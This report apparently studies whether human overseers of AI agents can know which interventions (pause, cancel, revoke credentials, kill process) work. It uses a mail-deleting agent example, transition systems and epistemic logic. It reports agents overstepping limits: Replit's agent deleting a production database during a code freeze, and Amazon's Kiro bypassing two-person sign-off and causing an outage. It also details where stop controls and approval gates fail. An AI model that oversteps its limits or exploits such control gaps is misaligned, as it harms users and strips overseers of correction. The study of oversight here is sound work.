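# Can Human Overseers of Learned Agents Know Which Interventions Are Available to Them?

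## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The question is whether human overseers of learned agents can know, at a given moment, which interventions are available to them. An overseer is a person or team that supervises an AI agent while it works and steps in when it goes wrong. A learned agent is a system that acts towards goals and whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. An intervention is anything the overseer can do to change, pause or end what the agent is doing. It is available if the system would accept it in its present state and it would have the intended effect in time.

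Whether overseers can know which interventions are available is a different question from whether those interventions exist. A stop button might exist but work only for the first ten seconds of a task, and an overseer who doesn't know about this limit will trust it for too long. An overseer can also know that no intervention will work any more, which is useful if the knowledge comes early enough to change what the overseer does beforehand.

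### Where the question comes from

Engineers were the first to meet this problem, in what they call supervisory control, where a person oversees a machine that runs by itself. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) follows the engineer Thomas Sheridan in describing the supervisor's job as commanding the machine, monitoring whether it behaves as it should, and correcting it when it does not. The paper distinguishes two kinds of knowledge the supervisor needs to do this. The first is knowledge of the current state, which the supervisor reads off the displays, and the second is knowledge the supervisor already has of how the machine behaves in general. For example, a driver can see on the speedometer that the car is doing 40 miles an hour, but has to know already that this may bring a ticket where the limit is 25.

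Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, call the typical failure "mode confusion". The user thinks the system is doing one thing when it is doing another. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, give the example of cruise control, where the driver must know whether the system is engaged and how it will respond to the gas pedal or the brake. They add that such confusion has sometimes led to accidents.

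The third source is alignment theory, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend and discusses the matter as "loss of control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize much of this literature for never establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working control loop. A control loop repeats three functions in order. Sensing takes in the state of the environment, decision-making maps that input to an action, and intervention carries out the action, so that the next round of sensing can register what it changed.

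An overseer uses its knowledge to make decisions. Chin and colleagues cite the Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and the cybernetician Ross Ashby published in 1970, and interpret it as requiring a decision-maker to have a good model of whatever it is trying to influence. Without a good model of the agent, then, an overseer cannot work out what its interventions will do.

### A mail-cleaning agent

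Suppose a company gives an employee an agent that deletes old mail. The agent begins idle. When the employee, who is its overseer, gives the command "start", it goes through the mailbox and lists messages to delete. "Pause" stops it and "resume" lets it continue. At some point the agent may send its list to the mail server as a deletion job. From then on the server does the deleting, the agent only waits, and "pause" has no effect. The screen shows "working" both before and after the agent sends the job. When the server is done, the notice "finished" appears and the agent is idle again.

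| State | Step | Kind of step | Next state | Screen then shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | start | command | working | "working" |
| working | pause | command | paused | "paused" |
| paused | resume | command | working | "working" |
| working | the agent submits the deletion job | internal action | submitted | "working" |
| submitted | finished | observation | idle | "idle" |

The table is a transition system, a model made of states and labelled steps between them. Combéfis and Pecheur write it as ⟨S, L, s₀, →⟩, where S is the set of states, L the set of labels, s₀ the initial state, and → the set of permitted steps. Each step is a triple of a state, a label and a next state. The mail agent has four states, starts in idle, and has five permitted steps, one for each row of the table.

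The third column matters most for oversight. *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, 2014) defines the three kinds of action. The user triggers a command. The system triggers an observation, but the user can see it happen. The user neither controls nor sees an internal action. All internal actions carry the same label, τ, because nobody outside the system can tell one from another.

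A trace is the sequence of commands and observations up to a given moment, with the internal actions left out. If the agent starts, submits its job and finishes, the full sequence of steps is start, τ, finished, and the trace is ⟨start, finished⟩. The overseer has only the trace to go on, and a trace can fit more than one state. After ⟨start⟩ the agent may be working, or it may have taken the internal step already and be in submitted. In the notation of Combéfis and Pecheur, a double arrow stands for a visible action with any number of internal actions before or after it, so both of these hold:

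idle ⇒ working, by "start"

idle ⇒ submitted, by "start"

The working state accepts "pause" and the submitted state does not. The same doubt arises after every trace that ends in "start" or "resume", such as ⟨start, pause, resume⟩. There is no doubt after ⟨start, pause⟩, because only the working state accepts "pause", so the agent must now be in the paused state, where "resume" is available.

The overseer of the mail agent could not settle the matter by looking harder at the screen, because the display adds nothing to the trace. Combéfis and colleagues extended their models to cover displays after finding that interface designers typically think of a system as a set of state variables, only some of which the user can observe. In these models, each state has a value that the operator can observe while the system is in that state. The mail agent has four states but only three such values, and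 the two states that share a value are the same two that the trace fails to separate.

Moses and Shamo treat the point as one about knowledge. In their formalism, a person can distinguish two situations only if their information differs between them. Their example is a warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver knows that the fluid has not yet fallen below the critical mark, but not whether it is leaking. If the light itself may be broken, the driver does not know the fluid is above the mark either. For the mail agent's overseer to know that "pause" is available, it must therefore be available in every state consistent with the overseer's evidence. After ⟨start⟩, it is not available in all of those states. Closer attention or a perfect memory would not help the overseer, because there was nothing to notice.

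In Chin and colleagues' terms, the problem begins in sensing, as "insufficient granularity", and becomes apparent at intervention. They list several ways an intervention can fail besides breaking down altogether. It can come at the wrong time, as when a doctor rightly prescribes antibiotics but the drug arrives after the infection has spread. It can also be in the wrong place, like a fishing net in water with few fish. Clicking "pause" after submission fits both descriptions, because it comes too late to stop the job from going out and it targets the agent when the deleting now happens on the server. The timing problem suggests adding an earlier warning, while the placement problem suggests adding a cancel command at the mail server.

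### Three errors about interventions

Combéfis and Pecheur distinguish the system model, which describes what the system does, from the mental model, which describes what the user knows about it. This report calls the mental model the overseer's model. It is also a transition system, but it has no internal actions because it includes only what the overseer can do or see. An employee who had learned the mail agent from its screen would probably have a model with three states, idle, working and paused, in which "pause" works whenever the screen shows "working". That model is wrong in one of the three ways an overseer's model can be wrong.

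**Believing in an intervention that is not available.** The employee makes this mistake after the job has gone out. An affordance is a property of a thing that makes some action possible for someone equipped to perform it. *Technology Affordances* (Gaver, 1991) separates the affordance from the information about it, and uses the term "false affordance" for cases where the information suggests an action that is not possible. A vertical handle on a locked door is one example, because it suggests that the door can be pulled open. A "pause" button that stays lit after the job has been submitted is another. The false belief can do harm well before anyone presses the button, because an employee who expects to be able to stop the agent at any moment may let it work on a mailbox that a more doubtful colleague would have backed up first.

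**Not knowing of an intervention that is available.** Gaver uses the term "hidden affordance" for an action that is possible when nothing shows that it is. He cites a trial of on-screen buttons that users could move and edit as well as press. Users pressed them readily but did not spontaneously try to change them, which Gaver attributes to the buttons looking like solid, raised objects that suggested little besides pressing. With the mail agent, the error might come from experience. An employee who once clicked "pause" too late to stop the deletions may conclude that the button never works. Next time, clicking "pause" while the agent is still drawing up its list would stop it, but the employee just watches or asks the IT department to shut down the mail account.

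One overseer can make both errors about the same command. Combéfis and Pecheur construct a tiny system that accepts a first command and then either accepts a second command or produces an observation. They pair it with a user's model that contains every trace the system can produce. The user still believes that the second command is available at the start, when it is not, and may believe after the first command that nothing more can be done, when the system would accept the second. It is therefore not enough for an overseer's model to cover everything the system might do, so Combéfis and Pecheur replace this test with a stricter property, full control.

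**Knowing the intervention but misjudging its effect.** Gaver's scheme sorts cases by whether an action is possible and whether anything suggests that it is, so it has no separate category for an action that is possible and looks possible but has an unexpected effect. Combéfis and Pecheur take an example from earlier work, the semi-automatic transmission of a large vehicle. The transmission has three levels (low, medium and high) and eight internal states. Pushing the lever up from the low level leads to medium if the transmission is in first or second gear, and to high if it is in third. A driver who thinks only in levels knows that the lever can be pushed up but not which level that will lead to.

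This error is harder to notice than wrongly believing that an intervention is available, because the system accepts the command. It also tends to produce the other errors one step later. Suppose the employee thinks "pause" cancels the whole run and returns the agent to idle. The employee clicks it, the deletions stop, and nothing seems wrong. But the agent is now in the paused state, where "start" is not available and "resume" would continue the old list. Availability therefore has to refer to an intended effect, since in the same state "pause" is available for halting the work but not for abandoning it.

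A driver can hear the transmission shift up and down, so one who kept careful count would know which gear the vehicle was in and what the lever would do. Either better training or a gear indicator could therefore give drivers this knowledge. The mail agent's overseer would need an indicator, because submission makes no sound and training would not help.

### What "learned" adds

None of this depends on machine learning. The human-factors literature describes confusion about machines that engineers designed and documented. Moses and Shamo concede that even there, an operator's knowledge of a system of typical size is incomplete, because the system has too many possible behaviours. But their operator can be expected to know the rules in the system's specification, and their standard of adequate knowledge requires the operator always to recognise behaviour that departs from the specification.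 The analysis by Combéfis and colleagues also needs an existing model of the system as its main input.

Nobody has a complete description of how a learned agent behaves. Part of the mail agent is ordinary software, the harness, which gives the trained model its tools and permissions and passes on the overseer's commands. An engineer can read in the harness's code that "pause" does nothing after the agent submits its job. But training determined when the agent submits, and no document records it, so the overseer cannot look up when "pause" will stop working. The agent might submit after reviewing the whole mailbox or after the first forty messages. If it submits four seconds after "start", the overseer cannot look up whether that is a fault or how the agent normally works.

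Learned behaviour can also vary with context in ways that are hard to list in advance. The employee may have watched twenty runs on a personal mailbox and seen the agent take about ten minutes each time before anything disappeared. Those runs are decent evidence about personal mailboxes, but on a shared mailbox full of automatic notifications, the agent might submit its list almost at once because the choices are obvious. The transition system is the same in both cases, and so are the traces, which record the order of events but not their timing. On the shared mailbox, though, "pause" would be available for much less time than the twenty runs led the employee to expect.

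Retraining can also change which interventions are available. A supplier may replace the trained model inside the harness with a newer one that is better at recognising junk but also submits a separate deletion job for each folder as soon as it has read it. The commands keep their names and the screen looks the same. The employee's belief that they have ten minutes to change their mind was correct last week, and they can see no reason to drop it.

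## Listing what the agent can do and what the overseer can do

Before a learned agent runs, its overseer can list what the agent can do and what the overseer can do about it, even without a full description of the agent. Both lists describe more than the trained model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment it acts in, and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Updating the harness or moving the agent to another mailbox can therefore make either list outdated, even if the model stays the same.

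### What the agent can do

The list of the agent's actions starts with the tools that the harness declares and the permissions those tools run under. Suppose the mail agent has tools to search the mailbox, read a message and submit a deletion job. The harness signs in to the mail server with an access token, which software uses in place of a password, and this token also allows sending mail and changing filter rules. No tool uses those two permissions yet, but the overseer should still list them, because the next version of the harness could add a sending tool without needing new permission.

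An agent may also inherit permissions from a person whose job is much wider than the agent's task, in which case a list drawn up from the task alone would omit some of what the agent can do. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites Amazon's Kiro agent, which was assigned to fix a bug in 2025. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours.

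The next step is to add effects that arise only when tools are combined. Suppose the mail server sends a receipt to the mailbox after every deletion job. An agent that can find and delete messages can delete that receipt, which is the overseer's record of what an earlier job did. The agent could do this without bad intent, because a receipt looks like any other automatic notification. Checking every combination soon becomes unmanageable, because twenty tools give 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 sequences of three. It is more practical to start from the things worth protecting, such as the receipts or a folder of contracts, and ask which combinations of tools could affect them.

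How well this works depends on the kind of tool. Zhu and Cai consider a typed call to a programming interface the easiest to inspect, because the call specifies an operation and its arguments, and the service can check and record both. An agent using a mouse and keyboard can act on whatever is on the screen. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agent products and found both kinds of tool. Eight of the 13 business platforms act through connectors to customer databases, while all five browser agents click, type and navigate.

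The actions available to an agent that can write and run code are even harder to list, because the single entry "run code" covers every program the machine would execute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In one set-up, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could execute its own code in an isolated environment called a sandbox. For each game, it built a new set of tools that were not on any list beforehand. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it began with a program for navigation, added one for combat and one that modelled the patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened.

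Such an agent can act only on what its code can reach, meaning the files, network addresses and credentials inside the sandbox. ARC Prize saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out, though other agents have reached systems that their developers thought were closed to them. Staufer and colleagues found a documented sandbox or virtual machine for only nine of the 30 products, so overseers of many products have little information about these limits.

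A capability test gives a lower bound on what the agent can do. If the agent does something once in a test, the overseer can add it to the list. A failure does not make it safe to remove an item, since the cause may be a poor prompt, too few attempts or a missing tool rather than inability.

### The same model in a different harness

The harness alone can make a capable model look weak. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long record.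 The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output as before.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large gap in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on games it does not publish in full. With its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction, it scored 99.9%. These are the best results on each harness, and they come from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same settings the differences were:

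| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

An overseer who had seen only the 17.5% score would have listed these games as something Astra is bad at. The games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, as ARC Prize points out, so we shouldn't expect an equally large jump in office work. But the scores show that a model's failure in one harness is poor evidence of how it will do in another.

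A supplier could therefore change what the mail agent can do without retraining it or adding a tool. If a new harness kept the agent's notes between runs, the agent might recognise a mailbox it had cleaned before and submit its deletion job within seconds. Its list of tools and permissions would stay the same. Test results should therefore record the harness version and settings, and the overseer should repeat the test when either changes.

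### What the overseer can do

The overseer's list is ordered roughly from mild to drastic. Most entries are not among the mail agent's three commands ("start", "pause" and "resume"), because an overseer can also act on the software, accounts and machines around the agent.

| Intervention | What it acts on | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Send a message | The text the model reads | Yes, the model has to comply |
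| Refuse permission | One proposed action | No, if the harness really holds the action back |
| Pause | The harness's loop, which starts each new step | No, but the harness must check for the pause |
| Take over | The browser, document or task the agent was working on | No, if the harness keeps the agent out meanwhile |
| Undo | The agent's saved state and the effects of its actions | No, but someone needs a saved copy or a way to compensate |
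| Revoke credentials | The services that accept the agent's requests | No, but those services must notice the change |
| End the process | The running program | No |
| Cut network or power | The machine or its connections | No |
| Withdraw the model | Every agent that runs on that model | No, but the supplier must act |

The table leaves out edits to a network's activations, whose effects are a subject of their own.

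A message is the only entry whose effect depends wholly on the model. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment on this dependence with two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The agent runs a harmless health check on a server, and after its first or second command a halt notice arrives, in one version as part of the command's output. The agent counts as having stopped only if it issues no further commands. A prohibition, however firm it sounds, is also just a request to the model unless software enforces it. Wang and colleagues recount how Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database in July 2025, during what the agent afterwards called "an active code and action freeze".

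Further down the table, the overseer depends on other software instead. Even "pause" has to cover several cases. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) discusses what a stop should mean for tools already running, open approval requests and helper agents the main agent has started. A harness can check for a stop once per step, which adds little overhead but allows a tool to start between checks. Checking before every tool start and every new request to the model prevents this. Two products with the same button may handle a stop differently, and the overseer cannot tell how from the button alone.

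Often the work has moved to another system, as when the mail agent submits its job. *Airlock* (2026) compares how common agent software handles such cases. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, one side can request cancellation, but the receiver may ignore the request and "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Agent2Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, provides for an attempt at cancellation but doesn't guarantee success. In both cases, the work may continue elsewhere even if the agent cooperates fully.

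Takeover goes further than a pause because the user does part of the task. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe products where the user can take control of the agent's browser, and one, Cocoa, where the user can assign individual steps to the agent or to themselves. They note that the value of these controls depends on what happens to actions in progress. The system might abort the current step immediately or finish it, and a user who takes over without knowing which it did may repeat an action or build on a half-finished one.

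"Undo" can mean restoring the agent or restoring the world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback to include both returning the system to a saved checkpoint and running compensating actions for effects that have already gone through. Many existing rollback features do less. In *Airlock*'s comparison, LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, rolls back the state of the agent's own workflow, which would not restore a deleted message. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible for consequential and irreversible actions.

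Drastic interventions need less cooperation but tend to affect more than the overseer intended. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an extreme case. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models. This narrow intervention was not available because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the company withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Worldwide access returned only on July 1.

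### Four tests of availability

The definition of "available" gives the overseer three questions to ask about each entry on the list, and authority adds a fourth.

1. Would the system accept the intervention now?
2. Would it have the intended effect?
3. Would that effect come in time?
4. Does this overseer have the authority to do it?

Overseers can easily confuse acceptance with effect, because a screen that shows "paused" or "cancelled" seems to confirm both. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether accepted commands took effect in six open-source agent frameworks. Its small test programs used no AI model, so any failure had to come from the framework. Five of the six frameworks have an approval gate, which holds an action until a person decides. In all five, when the agent's plan contained a gated action and another action in the same step, the gate held only the branch with the gated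 action. The other action went ahead while the run was supposedly paused, and rejecting the request could no longer prevent it.

Khan also connected real models to unmodified frameworks. Actions got through in 215 of 1,200 runs, and they did so every time a model produced a plan of the dangerous shape. On more natural customer-service tasks, though, the models made their changes one at a time, which didn't trigger the fault. It is therefore hard to say how often an ordinary user would encounter it, and an overseer could reject actions successfully for months and still be wrong about the gate.

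Answering the third question requires a definite deadline. Khan uses the "commit point", after which a tool cannot take back its effect on its own. For example, a tool that sends email reaches this point when it hands the message over for delivery. An intervention is in time if it takes effect before the commit point, and the overseer has to allow time for noticing the problem, deciding what to do and reaching the control. Cancellation can miss the deadline even when the overseer acts quickly. In some of Khan's tests, a tool's effect occurred after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out.

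Authority matters because the same control can be available to one person and not to another. Perez objects to the idea of a kill switch because a switch is only a device, and stopping a system also requires someone with the right to use it. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems through a "stop" button or similar procedure, but in Perez's reading it does not specify in enough detail who may stop the system and when. His simplest example is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press and which works at once. The button passes all four tests, yet in February 2026 riders at a Massachusetts station walked past a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it.

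Perez also examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly eighty percent of them. Where someone could have stopped it but nobody did, what was missing was usually legal or institutional power for informational, economic and societal harms, and technical means for agentic systems and physical harms. The proportions are rough because two language models coded the incidents, under rules that Perez fixed in advance. Still, they suggest that for agents the first three questions deserve at least as much attention as the fourth.

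The mail agent shows how the tests work together. Suppose it has just submitted its job, and the employee wants the mailbox to keep or regain its messages. The server needs three minutes for the job and does not check the agent's token again after accepting a job. The IT department usually takes ten minutes to answer a call. A dash means that a test is unnecessary because an earlier one failed.

| Intervention after submission | Accepted? | Effective? | In time? | Within the employee's authority? |
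|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type "stop" to the agent | Yes | No, the server is doing the deleting | – | Yes |
| Refuse permission to submit | No, the job has gone out | – | – | Yes |
| Pause | No | – | – | Yes |
| Take over by cancelling the job on the server | Yes | Yes | Yes, it takes seconds | No, administrators only |
| Undo by restoring a backup | Yes, if the employee made one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
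| Revoke the agent's token | Yes | No, the server does not check it again | – | Yes |
| End the agent's process | Yes | No, the server carries on | – | Yes |
| Cut power to the mail server | Yes | Yes, for messages not yet deleted | No, the server room is ten minutes away | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | No, the server does not use it | – | No, supplier only |

Only the backup passes, and only if the employee thought of it before clicking "start". While the agent was still working, pausing it, revoking the token or ending the process would each have passed all four tests. The overseer therefore needs to apply the tests separately for each state of the agent.

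The row about cancelling the job shows that getting authorization can take more time than the overseer has. The employee isn't allowed to cancel the job but can call someone who is, and the cancellation then comes seven minutes too late. If the company let employees cancel their own deletion jobs, they would gain an available intervention without any change to the agent.

### How much thought an intervention takes

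The order from mild to drastic says little about how hard an intervention is to carry out. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, sorts interventions by mental effort, by which he means how much planning they take and how far the person has to adjust the plan as feedback comes in. His taxonomy has six levels:

1. Interrupt and later resume, as when a driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed.
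2. Take detailed control for a while, for instance through a construction site, or change a single decision.
3. Change data, a threshold or a rule for the current case.
4. Make such a change as an experiment and watch what it does.
5. Make a change for a future period or for future cases, such as reducing the watering of a garden for some days, where feedback comes late.
6. Influence several connected processes and keep track of side effects, as when someone delays several appliances in a smart home until the sun is back.

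Ending the mail agent's process is drastic but takes one click. Taking over from the agent is milder and much more work, because the employee has to read a half-finished list, work out how the agent was choosing and decide where to continue. This takes time, so a demanding intervention may fail the third test for one overseer and pass it for a more practised one.

Herrmann uses "intervention" more narrowly than the list above. For him, an intervention is always temporary, and the automated system stays active in the background, ready to resume. This excludes emergency stops and permanent changes to the system's settings. He explains why with the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which may brake unnecessarily when cars cut in from a highway ramp. Some drivers therefore switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a fixed time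 would remove that risk. He adds that people tend to avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly. An overseer may therefore know that a drastic intervention is available and still put off using it until it is too late.

Herrmann derived the six levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test them on users. Testing would currently be difficult, because he found only isolated examples, such as the party mode of a heating system, and no complete interface built on these principles. The levels are useful for spotting gaps in a list of interventions, such as when a product offers "stop" but nothing between that and doing the whole job by hand.

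### What agent products document

Several surveys suggest that such gaps are common. In the AI Agent Index, which describes products as of the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four others, Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, although these agents can run autonomously. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had begun. Five of the 30 had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Three agents for programmers asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as payments.

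These figures describe what is documented. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and tried out some interfaces, but they did not test how the agents behave, and only four companies sent substantive comments. An agent with no documented stop control may therefore still have a working one, but an overseer cannot plan around a control that nobody has described. Khan's results are also a reason not to assume that a documented control does what its name implies.

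Newer information on the frameworks beneath such products supports the same conclusion. *Airlock* lists no stop or cancel command for CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents. CrewAI instead relies on limits on time and number of steps. LangGraph can cancel runs one at a time or in bulk, but a tool call may have started before the cancellation. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel has an experimental feature for cancelling a group of agents, but agents that have already received their messages continue.

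Feng and colleagues reviewed 22 systems and found that many developers show users the agent's plans and actions, but few report whether its sandbox is working, such as whether anything has leaked out. Without those reports, an overseer can watch each step and still not know whether the boundary on the first list is intact.

Wang and colleagues studied 695 reported incidents and conclude that users need controls between full delegation and full manual work. They also conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set up the agent as well as on the model. Because the incidents come from public collections of things that went wrong, they cannot show how often a missing control causes harm. The Index gives an example of a missing control. On some business platforms, overseers can only stop every agent or retract the deployment, so halting a single run means interrupting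 everyone else's.

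## Knowing that some intervention would work and knowing which one

An overseer often cannot tell which state the agent is in, so she has to apply the four tests of availability to every state that fits what she has seen. If at least one intervention passes in each of those states, even if it isn't the same one, she knows that she has a way to stop the agent. But she may not know which intervention to use, because one that passes in one state may fail in another. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, makes this difference precise.

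### Two servers and one press

Suppose the company can run the mail agent on either of two servers, A and B. Software picks one each time the agent starts, and the employee's screen does not show which. Each server has a switch that stops the agent if it is running there. The employee notices that the agent is about to delete a folder of contracts, and she has time to press only one switch.

| | Agent on A | Agent on B |
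|---|---|---|
| Press switch A | It stops | It carries on |
| Press switch B | It carries on | It stops |

Each column contains a success, so she knows that one of the switches works. But neither row has a success in both columns, so she does not know which switch to press.

The definition of knowledge used here goes back in AI research to Moore's *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action* (1977), which bases a logic of knowledge on possible worlds. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what the person knows. A course handout from the University at Buffalo (2003) lists Moore's axioms, including one that counts the actual world among the compatible worlds. This means nobody can know something false, so an overseer with a mistaken model has only beliefs.

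With states in place of worlds, the definition fits on one line:

K φ is true in state q if φ is true in every state q′ such that q ~ q′

Here φ is any statement, K means "the overseer knows that", and q ~ q′ means that she cannot tell q and q′ apart. Let W(i) mean that intervention i, carried out now, would have the intended effect in time, and let ∃i mean "there is an intervention i such that". The two kinds of knowledge are then:

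K ∃i W(i): in every state she cannot rule out, some intervention works

∃i K W(i): some one intervention works in every state she cannot rule out

The two formulas differ only in the order of K and ∃i. The upper one requires every column of the table to contain a success, while the lower one requires a single row to contain only successes. Such a row puts a success in every column, but the reverse doesn't hold, as the example of the two servers shows. The survey *Beyond knowing that* (2016) uses the philosophers' names for the two patterns, *de dicto* for knowing that something suitable exists and *de re* for knowing of a particular thing that it is suitable.

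If a status light always showed the right server, the employee would know which intervention would work, because the two states would look different to her. But if the light can lag when the agent moves between servers, she cannot rule out that the agent is on B when the light shows A, so she still would not know which intervention would work.

A master switch that ends the agent on both servers would also work, even though she wouldn't know which server the agent was on. Naumov and Tao make the same point in *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) with a traveller at a fork where one road leads to prosperity and the other to death. The traveller knows that one of the roads is good but not which one. In a variant, going left leads to prosperity from either place she might be standing, so she knows how to reach prosperity without knowing where she is.

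### Strategies an overseer can carry out

A strategy assigns an action to each state. "Press A if the agent is on A, and B if it is on B" is a strategy that never fails, but the employee cannot follow it, because it prescribes different actions in situations that look the same to her. A uniform strategy prescribes the same choice wherever she cannot tell states apart. Jamroga and Dix (2006), in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed ∆P2-complete*, define it as a function s from states to actions that meets two conditions:

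s(q) ∈ d(q)

if q ~ q′, then s(q) = s(q′)

The set d(q) contains the actions available to her in state q, and ∈ means "is one of". Two servers and two switches give four possible strategies, and only "always press A" and "always press B" are uniform.

To know what to do, the employee needs a single uniform strategy that succeeds from every state she cannot rule out. Jamroga and Ågotnes (2007), in *Constructive Knowledge*, describe a robber in front of a safe, where a wrong code locks him in the vault. "Type 23087" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe if the banker happens to have set that code. The robber knows that some such strategy would succeed, but not which one. Similarly, "always press A" is a uniform strategy that works whenever the agent is on A, but the employee does not know it will work unless she can rule out the states where it fails.

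Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability. At the highest, a person has a winning strategy she can carry out and knows which one it is. At the second, she knows she has such a strategy but not which one it is. At the third, she has one but may not know it, like an employee who has never heard that the servers have stop switches. At the lowest, she may happen to do the right thing, although no uniform strategy would guarantee it. The robber is at this level before the banker has set the code. No fixed number is sure to match, but he may later type the right one by luck.

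Both papers assume that people know which actions are available to them, so d(q) and d(q′) must be the same whenever q ~ q′. The mail agent violates this assumption because it accepts "pause" in only one of two states that the employee cannot tell apart. Treating the click itself as the action satisfies the assumption, since she can click in both states, even though nothing happens in one of them. But she still does not know what her click will do. Knowing which commands a system accepts also has its own conditions.

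### From knowledge to know-how

Moore (1985) argues in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* that someone with a plan must check whether he has the information to carry it out, as well as whether its physical prerequisites are met. A working stop switch satisfies only the physical prerequisites. *Moore – knowledge and action*, an overview from Oxford's computer science department, notes that his formalism also allows a person to act in order to find out how to reach a goal, as an overseer does when she opens a server console to see where the agent is running. Munindar Singh, however, judges that Moore studied the knowledge needed to execute plans rather than know-how as such.

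A separate line of work studied what a group can bring about no matter what everyone else does. The best-known logic from this work, alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), assumed that everyone could see the full state. The first extension with knowledge still allowed strategies that were not uniform, so the robber counted as able to open the safe. Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) showed that such a logic must restrict the strategies it allows, and they distinguished knowing that one has a suitable strategy from knowing the strategy itself. As *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) explains, they also introduced an operator for cases where one group has a strategy and another group knows that it will work. For example, an engineer who can see which server the agent is on but has no access to the switches could tell the employee which switch to press.

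Jamroga and Ågotnes replaced such specialised operators with a general one for "constructive" knowledge, written 𝕂 here. They took the name from constructivism in mathematics, which holds that proving something exists requires finding or constructing it. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ means that person a has a uniform strategy for bringing about φ, then K⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ means that a knows she has one, and 𝕂⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ means that she knows which strategy it is. To define 𝕂, they evaluate formulas in a set of states at once, so the same strategy has to work in all of them.

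The logic also covers knowledge spread over several people. In one example, a company cannot tell which of three phases the market is in, and the right time and way to start production depend on the phase. One consultant can recognise the first phase and another the last. In the middle phase, neither can identify the right plan alone, but together they can, by ruling out the other two phases. Two people watching different dashboards of the same agent might similarly be able to identify the right intervention together, if they talk to each other in time.

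Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, made know-how the basic notion. Kh(ψ, φ) means that a person knows how to achieve φ given ψ. It is true if a single sequence of actions is certain to reach φ from every state where ψ holds, and each step is possible wherever the earlier steps may have led. Wang's counterexample is a doctor with two treatments for the same symptom. Either would cure the patient if matched to the right cause, but the wrong one may kill. The doctor could cure the patient if told the cause, but does not know how to do so given only the symptom.

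Wang's plans can have several steps, so an overseer may have a plan that works even if she never finds out which state the agent is in. Suppose the company lets employees cancel their own deletion jobs. After "start", the mail agent may still be working, in which case only "pause" helps, or it may have submitted its job, in which case only "cancel" helps. No single click is sure to prevent further deletions, but "pause" followed by "cancel" is. The first click keeps an agent that is still working from submitting its job, and the second withdraws a job that was already submitted. The reverse order can fail, because the agent may submit between the clicks. The employee therefore knows how to stop the deletions as long as she knows the right order and has time for both clicks.

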